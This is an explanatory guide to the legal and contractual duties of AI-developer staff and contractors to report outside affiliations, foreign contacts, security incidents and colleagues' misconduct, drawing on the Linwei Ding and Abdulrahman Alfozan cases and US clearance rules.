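# When AI Developer Staff and Contractors Must Report Outside Ties, Access or Misuse

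## Who owes a duty to report, and where the duty comes from

Companies that develop advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have to trust some people with access that could cause great damage if misused. Security staff call these people insiders, meaning anyone with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises, information or people. Insiders include employees, contractors and recent leavers whose accounts or badges still work. Insider risk is the chance that an insider causes harm through that access, whether deliberately or through carelessness.

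One way to manage the risk is to have people report events such as a second job, an approach from a stranger, a lost laptop, or a colleague copying files for no clear reason. Who must report, and to whom, depends on several bodies of law that developed separately, most of them long before AI models were worth stealing. In the United States, where most of the leading developers are, a researcher without a security clearance (a government decision that a person may receive classified information) owes most of these reports to an employer and very few to the government.

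### What access at an AI developer can enable

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, and can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. California's AI safety law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by "internal or external parties", according to Kodama and Chen's *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), a guide for lab staff from the evaluation organisation METR.

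A person can do harm without access to a model's weights. Developers often keep "helpful-only" versions of a model, which have few or no guardrails, so that testers can find out what the model can do and not just what it refuses to do. Anyone with an account on such a version can ask it for things that the public product would refuse. But locking these versions away entirely would undermine the testing. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign as a way to comply with the EU AI Act, lists minimally guardrailed versions among the things an evaluation team may need, as far as model security allows.

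Results of tests that check whether a model can help with a chemical or biological weapon are sensitive because they include the prompts, the answers and notes on which requests succeeded. Anyone who reads them learns where the model's knowledge is good and how to extract it. Administrator rights are sensitive because the holder can give other people access or switch off the logs that would have recorded it. To reduce this risk, the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, guidance from an industry association of AI developers, recommends giving everyone only the access their work needs and requiring two or more administrators to cooperate on security-critical tasks.

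Practice has not always matched that advice. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites unnamed sources who said that anyone at OpenAI with access to its code could also see the technical details of many company projects. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protecting against insider and other threats.

A pending criminal case suggests how much a person might learn without accessing a model. In October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer. Prosecutors allege that he hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room where he had no authority to attend meetings, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI said it had no indication that he improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or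 customer data, according to the L.A. Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI conference room* (2026). Prosecutors have since alleged that he also uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, according to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026). His lawyer calls the allegations "wholly out of character" and denies any foreign plot.

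Disclosure rules look at both a person's access and their outside affiliations. An outside affiliation is a job, directorship, investment, funding source or continuing relationship outside the employer that could divide a person's loyalty. In 2024 the Department of Justice charged Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, with stealing AI trade secrets while he secretly worked with two companies in China. According to prosecutors, Google knew about his access but not his work with those companies. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that he was convicted in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages. Most people with outside affiliations or sensitive access do nothing wrong, but an employer that knows someone has both can decide whether the combination needs a safeguard.

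### Duty, permission and protection

People often run together three legal positions that have little to do with each other.

- A duty to report exists where a law or a contract penalises a person for keeping quiet.
- A permission to report exists where the person may speak or stay silent, and the employer has no lawful way to forbid the report.
- Protection from retaliation exists where the employer may not dismiss, demote or otherwise punish a person for a report.

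SB 53 shows the difference between the first position and the other two. It bars developers from using a contract or policy to stop certain safety staff from taking evidence of catastrophic risk to the authorities, and it bars retaliation against them. These protections do not require employees to report, and Kodama and Chen describe nothing else in the law that does.

Conversely, an employee can have a duty to report but little legal protection for doing so. Suppose an employment contract requires staff to follow a company handbook, which tells them to report any colleague with an undeclared consultancy. California's general whistleblower statute protects reports of a violation of a law or regulation, but a consultancy that breaches only the handbook may not violate either. An employee who reports it depends mostly on the employer's own promise not to retaliate.

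Reports also differ in whom they are about. A self-report discloses one's own ties, conduct or access. The person making it knows the facts, and the worry is what the employer will do with them. A peer report discloses someone else's conduct. The reporter usually knows only some of the facts, and a mistake can harm the person reported. A legal rule may require one kind of report without addressing the other, so a policy that only tells staff to "report concerns" doesn't make clear which they must make.

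### The contract, the clearance and the export rules

For most staff, the duty to report comes from a contract they signed. An employment contract usually binds the employee to a code of conduct, a conflict-of-interest policy and a confidentiality agreement, which contain the duties to declare outside work or report a security incident. A contractor's equivalent duties are in the agreement with the vendor and in whatever terms the vendor has accepted from the developer. Someone who breaches these duties can lose their job and sometimes owe damages, but the breach is not by itself a crime.

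Guidance and training create duties only when an employer turns them into terms. The Frontier Model Forum advises firms to train staff on insider threats to improve "peer-to-peer accountability", but this advice does not bind employees. OpenAI has given its staff a scenario in which a friendly parent at a San Francisco playground, who keeps asking about work, turns out to be a spy, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. Staff at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings. Whether an employee who meets such a parent must tell anyone depends on the company's policy.

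Federal rules place reporting duties personally on anyone who holds a security clearance, whatever the employer's handbook contains. Export-control law applies through the company, which may need a licence before it releases controlled technology to a foreign person (broadly, anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected refugee or asylee), so it has to ask about citizenship and immigration status. These export rules classify people by legal status, not loyalty. Alfozan is a Saudi citizen and a lawful permanent resident of the United States, according to Mint, so he falls outside the usual definition of a foreign person, and export screening would have had no reason to single him out.

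### Statutes that bind the company

The new AI safety laws place reporting duties on developers. SB 53 requires the developer to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and a large developer that fails to do so faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same general design but sets a shorter deadline. Under the EU Code, signatories report serious incidents, including the theft of model weights, to the European AI Office.

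Such a law still affects staff indirectly, because a company cannot report a theft it doesn't know about and so has good reason to write an internal reporting duty into its contracts. SB 53 gives large developers some further reason to do this, since it binds them to their published safety frameworks. If a framework promises that staff will report suspected theft within a day, the state can hold the company to that promise, while employees are accountable to the company.

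### Criminal law and misprision of felony

US law imposes no general duty to report a crime. Criminal law punishes acts much more readily than omissions, and a failure to act is normally a crime only if another rule already required the person to act. Judges have also doubted that a universal duty to report would be fair. In 1822, Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that a law punishing people every time they failed to accuse an offender would be too harsh.

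The closest federal offence is misprision of felony, section 4 of title 18 of the US Code. The U.S. Code's *Misprision of felony* (2011) sets a penalty of up to three years in prison for a person who knows of a federal felony and "conceals and does not as soon as possible make known the same" to a judge or other federal authority. The second "and" in that wording means that a person who stays silent commits the offence only if they also conceal the felony.

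The federal courts of the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, have a model instruction for juries that breaks the offence into five elements. Under the Ninth Circuit's *24.1 Misprision of Felony (18 U.S.C. § 4)*, the prosecution must prove that:

1. someone committed a federal felony;
2. the defendant knew of it;
3. the defendant knew that the conduct was a federal felony;
4. the defendant failed to notify a federal authority as soon as possible;
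5. the defendant did an affirmative act to conceal the crime.

The instruction also tells jurors that "Mere failure to report a federal felony is not a crime."

A researcher sees a colleague copy model weights to a private drive and knows that this is a felony. If she tells no one, she may have broken her contract, but the fifth element, concealment, requires an act such as deleting the log entry that shows the copying. Knowingly giving the police false information can also count, according to the law-practice site of Norton Tooby, which cites the Supreme Court's *Roberts v. United States* (1980) for the need for an affirmative act. Telling the company's security team does not count as notifying a federal authority under the statute, but failing to notify one is not an offence without concealment.

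One appeals court, the First Circuit, which covers Massachusetts, has read the statute more harshly. In 2007 it upheld a misprision conviction that rested on a guilty plea without proof of an act of concealment (*First Circuit Allows Guilty Plea for Misprision to Stand Under Plain Error*, 2008). The court reviewed only for plain error, the standard for objections that a defendant did not raise in time, so the decision is weak support for treating silence alone as a crime. Still, staff in Boston can be slightly less sure than staff in San Francisco that silence alone is not a crime.

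The leading recent case is *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan*. In 2016 hackers downloaded the names and driver's licence numbers of some 600,000 people from Uber's storage, while the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating the company over an earlier breach. Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, helped to arrange a $100,000 payment and a non-disclosure agreement that recast the hack as authorised research, and nobody told the Commission. A jury convicted him of misprision and of obstructing the investigation, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed both convictions. Judge McKeown (2025) wrote that access must be authorised when it happens, so a later agreement could not make the intrusion lawful. Prosecutors proved that Sullivan knew the hack was a crime by pointing to his earlier career prosecuting computer crime. They would find such knowledge harder to prove against a junior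 researcher.

The obstruction charge matters more for AI companies. Sullivan argued that he had no personal duty to disclose anything to the Commission. The court held that the jury must have found that he wilfully caused Uber to withhold the information, and Uber admitted that it had a duty to disclose. The court did not decide whether silence by a person without a duty can be obstruction. Federal law treats a person who wilfully causes an offence as if he had committed it. So a manager who wilfully causes a company to break its duty to disclose can be convicted even if the duty binds only the company.

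That reasoning applies only when there is a federal crime, which in Sullivan's case was obstructing a proceeding he knew about. A late report under SB 53 exposes the developer to a civil penalty under state law, and the Sullivan decision does not make it a crime for an employee to be slow to pass on the news.

### Where "by contract only" is wrong

SB 53 and the EU Code bind companies and protect people who report. Uncleared staff must disclose everyday matters, such as a side job, an investment or worries about a colleague, only if their contract requires it. But some statutes require them to disclose other matters.

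The clearest duty comes from section 951 of title 18, which requires anyone who agrees to operate in the United States under the direction or control of a foreign government or official to notify the Attorney General before acting. Violations carry up to ten years in prison. The Department of Justice's *FARA Related Statutes* lists exemptions for diplomats and, in most cases, people engaged in a legal commercial transaction. This duty to self-report applies to a lab researcher whether or not any contract mentions it. The same page lists a registration requirement in title 50 for people who have received instruction or an assignment in a foreign country's espionage service or tactics.

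Section 951 applies to people who agree to act under the direction of a foreign government or official, so foreign nationality or a foreign friend is not enough to trigger it. In one prosecution, the Department of Justice alleged that a defendant used a phone from an associate to communicate with China's Ministry of State Security, and travelled to Guangzhou to discuss pay and specific tasks with its officers. In Alfozan's case, NDTV, citing a court filing, reports an allegation that a Saudi royal in regular contact with him tried to recruit him for an AI venture. A job offer is not an agreement to take direction, and prosecutors had not charged Alfozan as a foreign agent when they announced his arrest. Many employers would still want to hear about such an offer, but only their own policies can require staff to report it.

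Some states go further than federal law in requiring people to report their peers. The Ohio Revised Code's *Section 2921.22 Failure to report a crime or knowledge of a death* prohibits anyone who knows "that a felony has been or is being committed" from knowingly failing to tell law enforcement. A separate clause covers violations of the state's computer-hacking provision. An AI company's remote employee in Ohio who knows that a colleague has stolen weights may therefore have to go to the police, subject to the section's exceptions, while an employee in California would not. The Texas Penal Code's *Failure to Report Felony* is much narrower. It applies to a person who observes a felony that may have caused death or serious bodily injury, which would rarely describe the theft of a file. Only a few states have their own misprision offence, and they treat it as a misdemeanour, according to CriminalDefenseLawyer's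 *Misprision of Felony*.

### Five people and their duties

The table shows how these sources apply to five people who might work on the same model. Section 951 and the federal offence of concealing a felony apply to all five, so the table omits them. For duties that come from a contract, the table lists the usual arrangement, but the signed agreement prevails if it differs.

| Person | Where the duty comes from | Who receives the report |
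|---|---|---|
| Uncleared researcher | Employment contract and the policies it brings in | The employer's compliance, legal or security team, or a manager if the policy names one |
| Cleared engineer | The same contract, plus federal rules that bind the clearance holder personally | The facility security officer (the employee who passes clearance holders' reports to the government); the ordinary company channel for contract matters |
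| Foreign national who tests models | Employment contract; export-control law also gives the employer reason to ask about citizenship and immigration status | The employer's export-compliance staff; the company, not the tester, applies for any licence |
| Vendor's contractor | Contract with the vendor, plus any developer's rules that the vendor has agreed to pass on | The vendor first; also the developer's security team if the agreement requires it |
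| Outside evaluator | The testing agreement and its terms of use, plus the policies of the evaluator's own organisation | The contact whom the testing agreement names at the developer; the evaluator's own organisation for conflicts of interest |

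## Telling the employer about outside work, investments and foreign contacts

The duty to declare an outside affiliation is mostly contractual, so its details differ between developers. A new employee with a consultancy or a stake in a start-up has to read the employer's code of conduct to learn what to declare.

Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange require listed companies, including Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to adopt a code of conduct for directors, officers and employees and make it public. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, dates Anthropic's stock market listing to November 2026, which brings it under a similar rule. OpenAI had not listed its shares by then, so no exchange required it to publish a code, though its staff may still have to follow an internal one. Even at listed companies, the public code often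 leaves the forms, thresholds and names of reviewers to internal policies.

### What a conduct code covers

Google's code of conduct, in the version it published in 2024, starts from a general test. Staff should ask whether an activity could give them an incentive, or appear to, to benefit themselves, their friends or family, or an associated business at Google's expense. If so, they should avoid it. The code then applies the test to common situations:

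- Outside jobs and advisory roles: staff should avoid a role with a competitor or business partner if it could sway their judgement in a way that harms Google.
- Board seats: staff should tell their manager before they join the board of any outside company, because directors owe legal duties to the company they direct.
- Start-ups: staff may not start a business that competes with Google.
- Investments: staff should avoid a stake in a competitor or partner if it could affect how they act at work. The size of the stake relative to their wealth matters, as does any control that it gives them.

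These rules come from a code written for a large company with many commercial rivals, so they mostly cover competitors and business partners. They fit foreign governments less well. An engineer who gives a foreign ministry free advice is not working for a competitor, so only the general test would cover this. A government may want a model's weights even if it has no product to sell, so a developer worried about this has to ask explicitly about government ties.

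### What to report

Second jobs and start-ups are the simplest case. They create a conflict if the outside business could use what the person knows from work. A researcher who teaches piano in the evenings usually has no conflict to declare, although some contracts require notice of any paid work. If she advises a chip start-up, she probably does have a conflict to declare, even if she is unpaid, because her advice will draw on what she has learned about her employer's plans.

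With investments, the size of the stake and the employee's influence over the company matter more than simply owning shares. Few employers need to hear about an index fund. An employer has more reason to know about a private stake in a company that sells it training data, particularly if the employee also helps choose suppliers. Some outside roles involve both work and a financial interest. A venture partner, for example, finds deals for an investment firm and may share in its profits, so an employee should list the role on a disclosure form even if he doesn't consider it a job or has put in no money of his own.

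Foreign funding includes research grants, scholarships that oblige the holder to return home and work, and government programmes that pay specialists to bring their skills to a country. Most of this funding is ordinary. An employer needs to know who pays, what they expect in return and whether the obligation continues. It learns very little from a scholarship that ended ten years ago with no further obligation.

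Job offers are harder to write a rule for. California law voids most agreements that stop an employee from joining a competitor, so staff there are free to look for other work, and an employer has a weak claim to hear about every recruiter's message. It has a better claim in narrower cases:

- the employee is working on a deal or a dispute with the organisation that made the offer;
- the offer comes from a foreign government or a body that it controls;
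- the recruiter asks for confidential information, or offers payment for it;
- the employee has accepted, or has started helping the new organisation before leaving.

Approaches by strangers differ from the other items because the person reporting may have no relationship to declare. OpenAI's training covers more than the playground scenario described above. According to Mint, company leaders have warned staff that outsiders may offer them money, eavesdrop in cafés or try to seduce them. Staff are also told not to wear the company's logo outside the office, to use privacy filters on their screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards after use.

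A useful report of an approach includes who made contact, where, what they asked and what the employee told them. The employee doesn't have to decide whether the stranger is a spy. The same friendly person may have asked three colleagues too many questions, and only the security team, with all three reports, can make the connection.

### When to report, and to whom

Employers can ask for a self-report at four points, and each of them catches something that the others miss.

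- On joining: the new employee lists existing jobs, board seats, investments and continuing obligations. The employer can then settle conflicts before it grants access.
- Before a new activity starts: the employee asks for approval before signing or taking money, while it is still easy to say no.
- On a change: the employee updates an earlier declaration, for instance when an approved start-up moves into the developer's field or takes money from a state fund.
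- Once a year: the employee confirms that the declaration is still correct. This catches gradual changes that never felt like an event.

Checks made only at hiring don't cover what people do later in the job. Aviv Nahum, who runs a company that sells insider-risk software, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the usual approach is to verify a person's identity and then trust what they do afterwards. It can miss threats that develop over time, according to Mint, which carried the article. Nahum has a product to sell, but the two criminal cases below partly support his view, since much of the alleged conduct that an employer would have wanted to hear about came after hiring.

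Whom an employee should tell depends on the matter. A manager can judge whether a side project overlaps with the employee's work, but may not know the law and may have a stake in the answer. Legal or ethics staff can apply the same standard across teams and keep the record. Approaches by strangers, requests for confidential material and possible contact with foreign intelligence should go to the security team, which can warn others and preserve evidence. If the policy names only "your manager", an employee with a sensitive matter should ask who else will see the disclosure.

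Consider a researcher who tests models for dangerous capabilities and wants to advise a small company that sells safety tests. Her employer could give four different answers:

- It approves, because the company doesn't do business with the developer or compete with it.
- It approves with recusal. The developer is thinking of buying the company's tests, so she may advise but takes no part in the purchase.
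- It approves with reduced access. The company has begun to train its own models, so she loses access to unreleased test results for as long as she advises it.
- It refuses, because the company has become a direct competitor. She must then choose between the role and her job.

She should get the answer in writing, along with the facts it was based on. A spoken approval will be hard to prove if her manager leaves, and if the company's business changes, she can tell from the written facts that she needs to ask again. The law also limits what an employer can ask about and refuse, especially for lawful activity outside working hours. A later section covers these limits.

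### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented case of undeclared outside work at an AI developer is that of Linwei Ding, the Google engineer introduced in the first section. According to the indictment, as summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, his conduct breached his employment agreement and a separate code of conduct that he signed on joining. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* names the company that first recruited him as Rongshu and the one he founded as Zhisuan.

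The table lists the prosecutors' dates alongside the points at which a disclosure rule would usually apply. The right-hand column is based on the kinds of rule described above, not on court findings.

| Date | What prosecutors say happened | Disclosure point |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Google hires Ding, who signs the agreement and the code | Declaration on joining; prosecutors describe no outside role at this date |
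| 21 May 2022 | He begins uploading confidential files to a personal account | None for outside work; the duty of confidentiality already forbids the copying |
| 13 June 2022 | Rongshu's chief executive sends emails indicating an offer of the post of chief technology officer | Report before accepting, or at once if the policy covers offers |
| October 2022 to March 2023 | He is in China and joins investor meetings; investors hear that he is Rongshu's chief technology officer and owns 20% of it | An outside job, a senior post and a shareholding, each of which he should declare |
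| 2 May 2023 | The uploads end | None for outside work |
| By 30 May 2023 | He has founded Zhisuan and is acting as its chief executive | A business in Google's own field, which needs more than a declaration because the code bars competing start-ups |
| 24 November 2023 | He presents Zhisuan to investors in Beijing | Foreign funding, and an update to any earlier declaration |
| December 2023 | Another employee scans his badge at a Google building while he is in China | No self-report is due, but both of them are misusing access |

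Later in 2023 Ding also applied to a programme backed by the Chinese government that uses funding and investment to attract technology specialists, according to court records reported by Mint. A rule on foreign funding would usually require an employee to report such an application, at the latest when the programme accepts it. Prosecutors say Ding did not tell Google about either company.

His employer learned about the businesses late and from an outside source. According to the indictment, Google found out at the end of December 2023 that he had appeared at the Beijing conference as chief executive of Zhisuan, a company he had not declared. This led Google to suspend his access and search his network activity history, where it found the copied files he had uploaded in 2022 and 2023.

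The dates also show the limits of a rule on outside jobs. On the prosecutors' account, the copying began about three weeks before the emails about the post, so an honest declaration on 21 May 2022 might have listed no outside role. But Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports the prosecutors' claim that he began the thefts while the Chinese company was trying to recruit him. If so, a rule that covered serious approaches as well as accepted jobs could have applied from the start. If Ding had reported the offer on the day of the emails, Google would have had a reason to review his access more than ten months before the uploads stopped.

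In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. His lawyers had argued that many Google employees and contractors could see the documents, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft counts but threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding, while copying the documents, knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

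On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison and two years of supervised release, as NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports. He also ordered Ding to pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the State Department has since sanctioned Ding's business network and that he is appealing against his conviction.

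None of the counts charged Ding with failing to declare an outside job, which was a matter between him and Google. The partial acquittal also matters for disclosure policy, because undeclared work for a company in China was strong evidence of a conflict of interest but did not prove that he meant to help the Chinese state. An employer that reads a declaration, or finds that one is missing, should judge a conflict of interest separately from any intent to help a foreign state.

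### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Alfozan's case, unlike Ding's, has not produced a verdict. Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with one offence, the unlawful interception of oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November 2026, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*. No court has found that he recorded anyone, stole trade secrets or worked for Saudi Arabia.

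Some of his outside affiliations were public. Raed Ventures, a Riyadh investment firm, lists him as a venture partner. Prothom Alo's *ওপেনএআইয়ে আড়ি পাতার অভিযোগ, গ্রেপ্তার সৌদি প্রকৌশলী* reports that the firm announced the appointment in February 2025 and said he would look for promising investments and help start-ups grow. Hindustan Times' *Who is Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI employee caught planting a recording device* appears to date the role to 2023. Both dates are before OpenAI hired him in July 2025, so a declaration on joining would normally include the role.

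He himself also said in a September 2026 podcast interview that he and other Saudi technology professionals in Silicon Valley had formed a group that advised Saudi organisations, including the kingdom's social insurance agency, according to La Nación's *Surgen más datos sobre el empleado de OpenAI que puso el micrófono*. A rule limited to paid jobs or competitors could easily miss such a group, but one that asks about "advice to a foreign government body, paid or unpaid" would cover it.

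Prosecutors allege that Alfozan also exchanged WhatsApp messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with the Saudi royal who tried to recruit him for an AI initiative. The royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and Alfozan answered "100", according to Cybernews' *OpenAI bugging suspect reportedly in contact with Saudi royal* (2026). It is unclear from the filing whether the royal told him to record anything or take information.

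Prosecutors also allege that in August and September 2026 he was in contact with representatives of the Saudi communications ministry, including the minister. They say he repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI tool, for details of the company's meetings with the ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. They also say he wrote to a member of the royal family in October about possibly joining an AI start-up after OpenAI's planned stock market listing. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei* recounts these allegations from a *Financial Times* report on court filings.

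If those allegations are true, he had reason to report the invitation to join the AI initiative, the contact with a ministry that was also dealing with OpenAI, and the talks about a future job, all of which came after he was hired. The contact with the ministry creates the clearest conflict. An employer that knew about it could have recused him from its dealings with the ministry and told him not to look up the meetings. He may have had an innocent reason to be curious, but he would then have known that looking them up was not allowed.

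It is unclear from the published accounts cited here whether Alfozan told OpenAI about Raed, the advisory group or his contacts with officials. Prosecutors say he acted without notifying anyone at OpenAI, but that passage is about the recordings, not the contacts. According to La Nación, OpenAI told the *New York Times* that it has a rigorous insider-risk programme and declined to discuss its oversight process. It would therefore be wrong to call his ties "undisclosed", since he may have declared some or all of them and OpenAI may have approved them.

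Alfozan's lawyer wrote that he "has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government" and has been open with investigators, including by giving them access to his phone, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). His lawyers describe him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse motive. Prosecutors found it suspicious that a member of the Saudi military had booked flights for Alfozan's wife and son after Alfozan's arrest. The defence replied that the man was her brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem.

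The two sides also disagree about what the evidence shows. The defence said in a motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that the defendant was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered foreign agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), a secondary report based on CNBC's. Prosecutors replied in a filing on 23 November that their investigation was continuing. They said they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings from OpenAI in September, many of which include discussion of "what may be trade secrets".

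On 24 November Magistrate Judge Alex Tse released him on a $1 million bond. He must wear an electronic monitor, keep a curfew, stay in northern California and avoid contact with OpenAI employees (Infobae, *El saudí acusado de grabar reuniones de OpenAI afrontará juicio en enero*, 2026). Prosecutors then asked the court to return him to custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia (KQED, *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*, 2026), and the court scheduled a hearing on that request for 3 December (Focal News, *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ*, 2026). *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) gives the trial date as 20 January 2027.

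### Executives and the people who review them

Engineers declare their outside ties to a manager or an ethics team. Because everyone on the ethics team works for the chief executive, the chief executive has to declare their own ties to the board or one of its committees, and the board has to be willing to act on the declaration.

When Sam Altman was briefly out as OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, the directors worried about how little they knew of his personal investments, according to Mint's *Sam Altman's side hustles blur the line between OpenAI's interests*. A new board promised to fix the problem. The article reports that Altman later asked OpenAI to lead a funding round for Helion, a nuclear-fusion company in which he is one of the largest investors. If he has told the board about the stake, the directors can judge the proposal without him, but they still have to decide whether he should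 be making it at all. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, has publicly backed Altman as the right person to lead OpenAI.

Personal relationships raise the related question of how much a board should ask a chief executive about his private life, and who would check the answer. Outlook India reported that Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia in November 2026, four days after its board announced an independent investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence operation had targeted him. The board said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised Nvidia's confidential information or US national security, and the company gave no specific reason for his departure.

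### Telling the Attorney General about work for a foreign government

Section 951 of title 18, a federal law, requires agents of a foreign government to notify the Attorney General before they act. An employer's approval does not satisfy this requirement, and someone who has notified the Attorney General may still be in breach of contract if she hasn't told her employer.

Under Justice Department regulations, the notice must give the agent's name and address, the foreign government or official, a brief description of the planned activities and their expected duration. In most cases it goes to the department's National Security Division. Notice may be required even if the activities are open and otherwise legal. For example, someone who agrees to arrange meetings in San Francisco on a foreign ministry's instructions may have to give notice.

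Most uncertainty concerns the words "direction or control". In *United States v. Rafiekian* (2021), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers Virginia and neighbouring states, held that to be a foreign government's agent, a person must do more than act in parallel with its interests or pursue a shared goal. An engineer who tells officials from her home country that she hopes it will build a strong AI industry is not their agent. She probably becomes one if she agrees to an official's request to find out what her employer is planning.

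Three questions help with the cases in between:

1. Is there a foreign government or official on the other side, or a private company with some state money?
2. Has the person agreed to do something in the United States at that government's direction, or only listened, given an opinion or received an offer?
3. Does an exemption apply, such as the one for legal commercial transactions?

Anyone who is still unsure after answering these questions needs advice from their own lawyer, not just the company's, before acting. The duty and the criminal penalty are personal, and the company's lawyers represent the company.

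Prosecutors have already used the law against an employee of a technology company. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, who had worked at Twitter, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had passed on private information about users linked to critics of the kingdom in exchange for hundreds of thousands of dollars, and he received a 42-month sentence, according to Mint.

### Whether a spy would fill in the form

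Someone who is stealing for a foreign government will not declare it, which is a valid but incomplete objection to disclosure rules. A person who has a colleague scan his badge while he is abroad, as prosecutors say Ding did, will also leave things off a disclosure form.

Some insiders use an invented identity. Anthropic warned in the filing for its share sale that it expects people to keep applying for jobs under false identities, Constantin reports. A conflict-of-interest form is useless against such an applicant, so the employer has to run identity checks.

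A declaration also cannot stop anyone from copying a file. In Alfozan's case, OpenAI's staff found the recorder themselves, and camera footage helped them identify a suspect. In Ding's case, logs of his network activity showed what he had taken. Access limits, logs and physical searches work whether or not the insider is honest. A developer with poor access control would be easy to steal from even if its disclosure form were thorough.

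But a disclosure rule is mainly for people who are not spies, including some who might later become spies. Anthropic's filing also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join. Suppose an engineer has declared that he advises a foreign research institute, and a year later his contact there starts asking about unreleased models. A designated person at work already knows about the relationship, so the engineer can report the change without first having to confess to the relationship. If he had hidden it, the contact could try to coerce him by threatening to expose it.

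A disclosure rule also lets an employer check what a person declared against public information. Alfozan's role at Raed was on the firm's website, and Ding presented his start-up at an investor conference. If a material role is missing from a declaration, the employer can ask why and restrict access while it waits for an answer, without first proving theft. Prosecutors had to prove what Ding knew and intended, and they failed on the espionage counts, but Google needed only to show that he had an outside company and hadn't declared it.

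This works only if the rule was clear. Someone who signed a form requiring him to list "any advisory role, paid or unpaid" cannot easily claim that he thought unpaid advice didn't count. If the form mentioned only "conflicts of interest", his excuse is plausible, and the employer learns little from his silence. Even a clear omission can be a mistake, so the employer should hear his explanation before treating him as a threat.

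We don't know how many thefts such rules prevent. The Ding and Alfozan cases became public because prosecutors charged them. When an engineer declares a foreign job offer and her employer moves her off a sensitive project, no one announces it, so we can't learn much from public cases about how often disclosure works. Those cases are also a poor reason to suspect everyone with ties abroad. The leading developers employ many foreign nationals, who often have relatives, former colleagues and past funders in other countries. If an employer asks staff to report every such contact, its security team will have to read thousands of harmless entries, and staff will have good reason to wonder why the employer wants the information.

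## What people with a security clearance must report

The US government requires people with a security clearance to report close foreign friends, private trips abroad, some debts and the conduct of cleared colleagues, which is much more than a typical code of conduct requires.

People can apply for a clearance only if a government agency or one of its contractors sponsors them for work that involves classified information. AI developers do such work when they supply models to defence and intelligence agencies. An engineer needs a clearance to install a model on a classified network or test it on classified data. The number of cleared staff will probably grow. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff and to start building a reserve of AI specialists outside government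 who can help when needed.

Most of the reporting duties come from two documents. *Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (SEAD 3), issued in 2017 by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), lists what clearance holders must report. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements* applies that list to companies that do classified work and adds duties for the companies themselves. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which supervises companies that hold clearances through the Defense Department, explains each item in *Industrial Security Letter ISL 2021-02* (2021). Under the letter, the duties also cover contractor staff whose clearance is pending.

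SEAD 3 also applies to people without a clearance who hold a "sensitive position". A position in or supporting an agency is sensitive if the person holding it could do material harm to national security, even without seeing classified information. DCSA's letter doesn't cover these people, so they should ask their government customer what to report.

### The list at each clearance level

Clearance holders must report an activity before they take part in it, or as soon as possible afterwards. The table shows what they must report at each level. The Secret column also covers the Confidential level and the Energy Department's "L" access, and the Top Secret column also covers the department's "Q" access.

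| Matter | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Unofficial foreign travel | Yes | Yes |
| Contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence entity | Yes | Yes |
| Close, continuing relationship with a foreign national | Yes | Yes |
| Worrying conduct by another cleared person | Yes | Yes |
| Applying for or receiving foreign citizenship; applying for, holding or using a foreign passport | Yes | Yes |
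| Attempts to obtain protected information | Yes | Yes |
| Media contact in which the journalist seeks protected information | Yes | Yes |
| Arrest; treatment for alcohol or drug use | Yes | Yes |
| Bankruptcy, or a debt more than 120 days overdue | Yes | Yes |
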